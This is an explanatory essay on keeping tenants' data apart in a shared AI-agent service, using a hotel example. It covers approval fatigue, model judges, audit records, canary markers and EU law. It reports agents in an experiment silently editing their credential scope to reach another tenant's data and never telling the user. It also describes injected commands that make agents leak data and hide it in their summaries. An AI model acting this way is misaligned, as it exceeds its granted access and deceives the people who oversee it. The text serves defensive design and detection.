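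A policy engine does not stop a harmful call that its rules permit. Ben may message hotel B's night manager, so the engine allows the message even though it contains the payroll line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that the information needed to judge an action may be outside the action itself. Here, that information is in an earlier lookup at hotel A.

Code can at least count how many records an agent reads. A limit of 500 guest records a day would stop Ana's assistant from reading 20,000 in an evening, although a thief could still take 500 a day for 40 days. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends circuit breakers that suspend an agent at a threshold without waiting for a person. To set thresholds, it advises collecting at least 30 days of normal activity from the riskiest agents, so those agents run for a month before anyone has tuned the detection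 rules. A fixed limit can protect the hotels from the first day, and the vendor can tighten it later. AWS's *Agentic security* suggests updating the baselines of normal activity as agents' behaviour changes.

### Asking a person

The same guidance calls for a person to review high-impact actions, regardless of the software's confidence. This helps only if the person reads the request. People tend to stop paying attention after many similar prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best data on it come from coding agents.

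Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people pay attention when the question is substantial. In an experiment, the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the model judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

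Anthropic has an interest in showing that its judge is better than manual approval, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Other evidence also suggests that manual approval has weaknesses, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing file problems and found that user review contributed to 105. In most of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and some prompts gave the user no useful information about the effect of a command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must supervise the agent while doing their own work.

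Asking a reviewer to approve more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds and approves the harmful one by habit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this approval fatigue on purpose.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested letting users write rules in advance, which might reduce prompts. The study had 113 participants with no software background, who each supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on a model judge, and a third wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

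The rule-writers got 10.9 prompts each instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than for people asked to approve every action and 14.5 points lower than for the judge. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because the user had approved them. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, since the group had fewer prompts. Yan concludes that people who choose "ask" put off the decision, and many then approve the action.

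A shared service also has to send approval requests to the right person. These studies concern people protecting themselves from their own agents. If Ana is trying to get hotel B's guest list, she will approve every request that helps her. Ben may mean well, but only A's owner can release A's payroll, so a request for it has to go to that owner.

### False alarms against leaks avoided

Suppose the hotel vendor adds a model judge. Let N be the number of tool calls it checks, q the share that would leak data, a the rate of false alarms, m the rate of misses and c the cost of one false alarm. The judge stops N × q × (1 − m) leaks, and the cost per leak stopped is

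c × (1 − q) × a / (q × (1 − m)).

The table below assumes a million calls a month, of which 100 would leak data, and €1 of staff time per false alarm. The first two rows use the error rates that Anthropic measured on ordinary actions and on the 52 real mistakes. Those rates come from coding, so a hotel's would differ.

| Case | False alarms a month | Leaks stopped | Cost per leak stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
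| Both steps of the judge (a = 0.4%, m = 17%) | 4,000 | 83 | €48 |
| Quick first step only (a = 8.5%, m = 6.6%) | 85,000 | 93 | €910 |
| Both steps, but attackers adapt and m = 90% | 4,000 | 10 | €400 |
| Both steps, but only one call in a million would leak | 4,000 | 0.8 | €4,800 |

Paying €48 to stop one hotel's payroll from leaking to another is cheap. The quick step alone stops about ten more leaks but adds 81,000 false alarms, so each extra leak stopped costs nearly €7,800. The last row shows what happens after the vendor has fixed credentials and row filters. Few leaks remain for the judge to stop, so stopping each one costs far more, and the vendor would do better to check only calls where purpose or volume matters, such as messages to other hotels and bulk exports.

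The calculation assumes that a blocked call stays blocked. If the vendor sends every alarm to a person who can overrule it, that person gets about 4,080 alarms a month, and one in 49 is real. A reviewer who refused only 13.6% of the calls behind the real alarms, like Anthropic's testers, would stop 11 leaks instead of 83. A reviewer who knows that the judge has raised an alarm may do better, but nearly all the alarms will still be false.

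Anthropic instead returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. Most false alarms then lead to one retry and take no staff time. But a hijacked agent can retry as well. Anthropic's software stops the agent after three refusals in a row. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Real misses are probably not independent, so the figure may be lower. For calls that send data out of a hotel, the vendor can prevent retries by ending the session at the first refusal.

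## What audit records can prove

Some leaks will get past the controls, for example when a model judge misses a payroll line or a programmer joins a table without its filter. The vendor then depends on its audit records, the log entries its software writes each time the agent uses a tool. It can search them for signs of a leak while the service runs, and after a leak it can work out whose data went to whom. If hotel B's owner or a regulator asks, it can also try to show that no leak took place. This last use is the hardest, because a log with no sign of a leak is evidence only if the log is complete.

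### What a record should contain

| Field | Detecting a leak | Reconstructing a leak | Showing that none occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, entitlement and time | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Hotel selected for the task, and scope in force | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Identifiers and owners of the returned rows | Needed | Needed, to list the people affected | Needed |
| Tool and arguments | Useful for spotting unusual volume | Needed | Not needed |
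| Tables and filters | Not needed | Needed, to find the faulty query | Useful, as evidence that the filter ran |
| Policy decision | Useful, since repeated refusals can be a warning | Needed, to find the control that failed | Not needed |
| Sequence number | Not needed | Useful | Needed |

Existing agent logs often lack basic fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes replaying recorded agent sessions through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. Without timestamps, the vendor can't tell whether Ben read hotel C's bookings before or after he stopped managing it.

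Suppose Ben has selected hotel A from the menu and asks for today's arrivals. The reservations server could write this record:

```json
{
  "sequence": 48211,
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:03Z",
  "principal": "ben",
  "actor": "hotel-assistant",
  "entitlement": [1, 2, 3],
  "selected_hotels": [1],
  "scope_in_force": [1],
  "tool": "get_reservations",
  "arguments": {"date": "2026-10-07", "limit": 50},
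  "tables": ["reservations", "guests"],
  "filters": ["reservations.hotel_id = 1",
              "guests.hotel_id = reservations.hotel_id"],
  "decision": "allow",
  "returned_ids": ["reservations:90417", "guests:3318"],
  "row_owners": [1]
}
```

The server should read `scope_in_force` back from the database connection when the query runs, and take `row_owners` from the hotel column of the returned rows. If it copies the scope into `row_owners` instead, the two will always match, even during a leak. Baig and colleagues found a similar fault in their own tests. An earlier version recorded a fixed verdict instead of computing one from the query's result, so the test could not fail.

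A program can then check each record i, for principal pᵢ at time tᵢ:

Owners(i) ⊆ Scope(i) ⊆ E(pᵢ, tᵢ)

The check requires every returned row to belong to a hotel in the scope, and every hotel in the scope to have been in the person's entitlement when the query ran. If Ana's query runs on a connection that still carries Ben's scope for hotel B, her record has scope {2} and entitlement {1}, so the check fails. It also fails if her scope is correct but a join brings in a guest record from hotel B, because `row_owners` then contains 2 and the scope doesn't.

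The check passes even when Ben is working on hotel A and the agent fetches hotel B's bookings under a token that covers both. Baig and colleagues report this weakness in their own log, which lists the tables a query read but not the filters it applied. If a user is entitled to both hotels, a query for the wrong hotel looks the same in that log as a correct query. Comparing `scope_in_force` with `selected_hotels` exposes the error, provided that Ben, not the model, selected the hotels.

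Log entries can also omit a table that a query read. When programmers on Baig's team wrote joins as plain text, the log named only the main table, so when a join read guest records without a filter, the log did not show that it had read them. Their query builder now records every table in the join.

These fields are enough to show who received which rows. Finding the cause is harder, especially if several agents worked on the request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, on which the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

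### Why the agent can't be the witness

The vendor can't rely on the agent's answers about what it did, or on its logged summary of its work, because the model writes both. A command that gets the model to fetch hotel B's guest list can also get it to leave that out of the summary. Baig and colleagues therefore judged every trial in their experiment from the tool server's log.

None of the 12 agents that got round the missing hotel parameter by changing their stored scope told the user. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar credentials by checking whether the agent had used a different scope file from the one it received. It found the five agents that had written a new file but missed the seven that had edited the original, because the file's location had not changed. A second detector compared the scope in force at each call with the scope the agent should have had, and found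 all 12.

A hotel vendor that watches only for unknown tokens would miss the same kind of editing. Signed tokens prevent it, but they don't prevent a change to the scope once it is stored on a database connection. Reading the scope back at query time catches that change too.

Some agents in the experiment used another trial's scope file from the same directory. The server recorded each of these calls under the trial named in the file, so a Claude trial that had leaked nothing appeared to have obeyed an injected command. The researchers found the error from the timestamps, since each trial ran once and its calls should have fallen within a few minutes of each other.

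Production logs usually work the same way, according to Baig and colleagues. If somebody steals Ben's token and copies hotel C's guest list, the record will show Ben's name. The vendor can reduce this risk by also recording the session and network address behind each call, and by issuing tokens that work only with a secret key held by the user's session.

A log can also show no attempts to reach another tenant's data because the interface leaves no way to record one. The trials that used MCP tools without a hotel parameter showed no attempts, whatever the agent would otherwise have requested. If the hotel vendor's log shows none either, that does not mean nobody is trying.

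### Microsoft 365 Copilot's missing entries

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's own files. When a user asks it to summarize a file, Microsoft's audit log normally records that Copilot opened the file for that user. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was trying to produce log entries to test a product when he noticed that some of these entries were missing.

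Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains how to reproduce the gap. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it, the log entry did not list the file. The user still needed permission to read the file, so no access rule failed. But an employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot without the audit log recording which ones.

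Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers did not have to install anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Korman objected that any organisation that had used Copilot before 18 August might have an incomplete log, and that some, such as healthcare companies, rely on these logs to meet legal requirements. He later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

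An independent test supports Microsoft's claim to have fixed the gap in Copilot's audit records. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) describes asking Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record now named the files. One test with one form of words can't show that every request leaves a complete record. Datadog Security Labs found a separate gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, where some changes to an agent's settings produced no log events although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged.

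The pattern suggests that Copilot's entry depended on which files the reply cited rather than which files the service had read, although Pistachio did not establish the cause. Microsoft records these reads only as Copilot interactions, not as ordinary file accesses by the user. Korman thinks this label is correct, but it meant that the ordinary file-access entries could not show the reads that Copilot's entry left out.

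A hotel vendor can test its own log the same way. It plants a document in a test hotel, asks the assistant for it in 50 different ways, including requests not to cite it, and checks that the log recorded every read. The code that fetches the document should write the record, so that the wording of the reply can't affect it.

### Showing that nothing happened

Suppose hotel B's owner asks whether hotel A's staff saw any of B's data in September. The vendor runs the check on every September record and finds no violation. This shows only that no recorded call leaked B's data. To answer the owner, the vendor must also show that the records are complete and unaltered.

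Software can make alterations detectable by chaining the records together. For each record rᵢ, it computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does, and ‖ means joining two texts. Changing or removing one record changes every later code. An administrator with full control could recompute the whole chain, so the vendor should regularly send the latest code to somebody outside the company, such as the hotels themselves.

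Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, checked agents' actions before execution and wrote tamper-evident records, which added a median delay of only 8.3 ms. A record written before a query runs can't list the rows it returns, so the server needs to add a second entry afterwards. If the server can't write the first entry, it should refuse the call.

Chaining cannot reveal records that the software never wrote. Copilot's log could have had an intact chain and still lacked the file names. To find such gaps, the vendor needs a count from another source. For example, it can compare the number of queries the database ran for the tool server's account with the number in the audit records. A maintenance script that bypasses the tool server would show up as a difference, as long as it uses the same account.

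If a shared semantic cache gives Ana an answer it stored for hotel B, no query runs, so the database has nothing to count. The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging every cache hit and flagging any where the requester's tenant differs from the tenant recorded with the stored item. It also recommends logging the user, query and document for every retrieval, so that a program can check each document against the user's permissions.

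Even complete records cover only what the software was built to record. They can show that no row from hotel B entered Ana's session, but not that she learned nothing about hotel B from response times. To trace whether data was passed on, the vendor also has to log each outgoing message with its recipient and flow label. Without those entries, the vendor can show that Ben was allowed to read hotel A's payroll, but not whether the agent then sent it to hotel B's night manager.

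### Planted markers

A vendor that has tested agent memory by planting a unique phrase in each hotel's data can also plant such markers in live data, for example as the name of a made-up guest. The markers reveal leaks without relying on the log's record of who owns each row. Zhang and colleagues call them canary tokens and suggest planting them in tenants' contexts at intervals, then scanning other tenants' output for them. This could reveal text left in a worker's memory after a failed task. They also suggest putting a marker in each session to detect two sessions sharing a cache entry.

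Scanning tool results is better than scanning only replies, because a model can receive a marker and not repeat it. The scan can also block the result before the model reads it. Like an exact-match output filter, though, the scan misses data that the model has paraphrased.

How well markers detect a leak depends on how many rows it exposes. If a hotel has R guest records, m of them markers, and a leak exposes k rows at random, the chance that at least one marker is among them is about

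1 − (1 − m/R)ᵏ

With 10 markers among 10,000 records, a leak of 20 rows includes a marker about 2% of the time, and a leak of 500 rows about 39% of the time. The vendor can detect many more leaks by placing markers in data that is likely to leak. One made-up arrival per hotel per day puts a marker in every complete arrivals list, so the scan detects the leak if Ana receives hotel B's complete list.

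The staff then have a guest who never arrives, and the occupancy figures are wrong by one room. The vendor could filter markers out of reports, but the filter might also hide a leaked marker, and the leak would go undetected. Separate test hotels avoid this problem and run the same code as the real ones, but they can't reveal a fault that affects only one real hotel, such as a wrongly tagged contract.

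### Cross-tenant tests at every release

Markers in test hotels also let the vendor test isolation before customers use a new version. An automated program can call each tool with a token for the first of two test hotels and check that the result contains that hotel's marker and not the other's. It then does the same for the second hotel. For a vendor with 40 tools, this takes 80 calls, and another 40 can cover a user like Ben, who is entitled to both hotels but has selected one.

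Requiring the hotel's own marker matters because a broken server that returns nothing would pass a test that only looked for the other hotel's data. Baig and colleagues included this kind of positive control when they tested their system with one real user's permissions. They queried every tenant table that the tools could read, and no query returned rows outside the user's entitlement. An unrelated entitlement returned only its own rows, which showed that the server wasn't empty. Their test covered only one user, so it could have missed faults that arise with other kinds of entitlement.

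The same test suite should include some less obvious cases:

- Run requests for the two hotels alternately over a single database connection, to expose a scope left behind by the previous request.
- Send requests with no scope at all, which should return nothing.
- Compare the list of protected tables with the live database, and stop the release if a new table with a hotel column has no policy.

Baig and colleagues run a check like the last one and recommend it to others. It found three wrong settings in their hand-written list of tables, and one of those settings made the tools return bookings that staff had deleted.

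The row filter is deterministic, so the vendor doesn't need to repeat each test thousands of times, as it would for a prompt rule. But the tests still cover only the tools, data and timing that somebody thought to include. For example, they may never catch two requests that interfere only when they arrive within the same millisecond.

A test with two customers is the natural way to look for a fault like the one in Asana's tool server. Running it at each release matters because any change, including one to a library or the database, can introduce such a fault.

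### The log is another copy of the data

If the vendor logs the full text of every tool result, its log will contain the guest lists of all 200 hotels in one place. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a leak in itself, and cite the example of a travel agent whose logging system stores customers' card numbers in plain text. They recommend measuring what share of sensitive fields the software masks before storage and monitoring who opens the logs.

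The log therefore needs the same row policies as the reservations table, so that hotel A's manager can review A's records but not B's. The log also shouldn't go to an agent with broad access. Tool arguments can contain text that a stranger wrote, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that attackers can steer agents that run IT systems by manipulating the monitoring data those agents read. A command planted in a log entry could otherwise reach an assistant that can read every hotel's records.

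Storing identifiers instead of contents reduces the danger. Microsoft's main audit log similarly holds information about each Copilot interaction but not the text of the prompt or reply, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. However, an investigator who needs to know what the agent told somebody then has to find the text elsewhere.

Deletion makes the choice harder. Suppose a guest asks hotel B to erase his data in March, and in April the vendor discovers that a February fault sent B's guest list to hotel A. If the log holds only `guests:3318` and the guest record is gone, nobody can tell him that his details leaked, but if the log holds his name, the vendor hasn't fully erased his data.

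As a compromise, the vendor can encrypt the personal details in each log entry with a key for that guest, and delete the key after a fixed period that covers most investigations. The chain stays intact because its codes were computed from the encrypted text. The conflict remains, because the vendor still has to choose the period and justify it to the guest. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists privacy protection for sensitive logs among the problems that need further work.

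Detailed records also have legal consequences. Office 365 IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot opened certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if Copilot only accessed them briefly while searching for an answer.

Finally, checking a log reveals a leak only after it has happened. If a fault exposes 40 guest records an hour and the vendor checks its log once a day, up to 960 records can leak before anybody notices. Asana customers' data may have been exposed for 34 days. Where it can, the vendor should compare the row owners with the scope before it releases a result to the model, because the same check it would run on the log can then stop the leak.

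### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation. Most hotel assistants probably fall outside the legal category of "high-risk". The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses it covers. A vendor that added a feature for screening job applicants could therefore have to meet this requirement.

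The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for those uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duty starts on 2 August 2028.

Article 12 doesn't mention tenants, entitlements or the scope of a query. It sets a minimum list of fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those fields are the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. Whether or not that reading of the law is right, hotels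 that want proof of isolation have to put the fields they need into their contracts.

The amending regulation also gives new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Office can inspect a provider's premises, copy its records and order it to keep any data needed to assess compliance. These powers cover AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. They would not normally cover a hotel vendor that buys its model from another company. But the Office could order a company that makes both the model and the assistant to keep logs it had promised customers it would delete.
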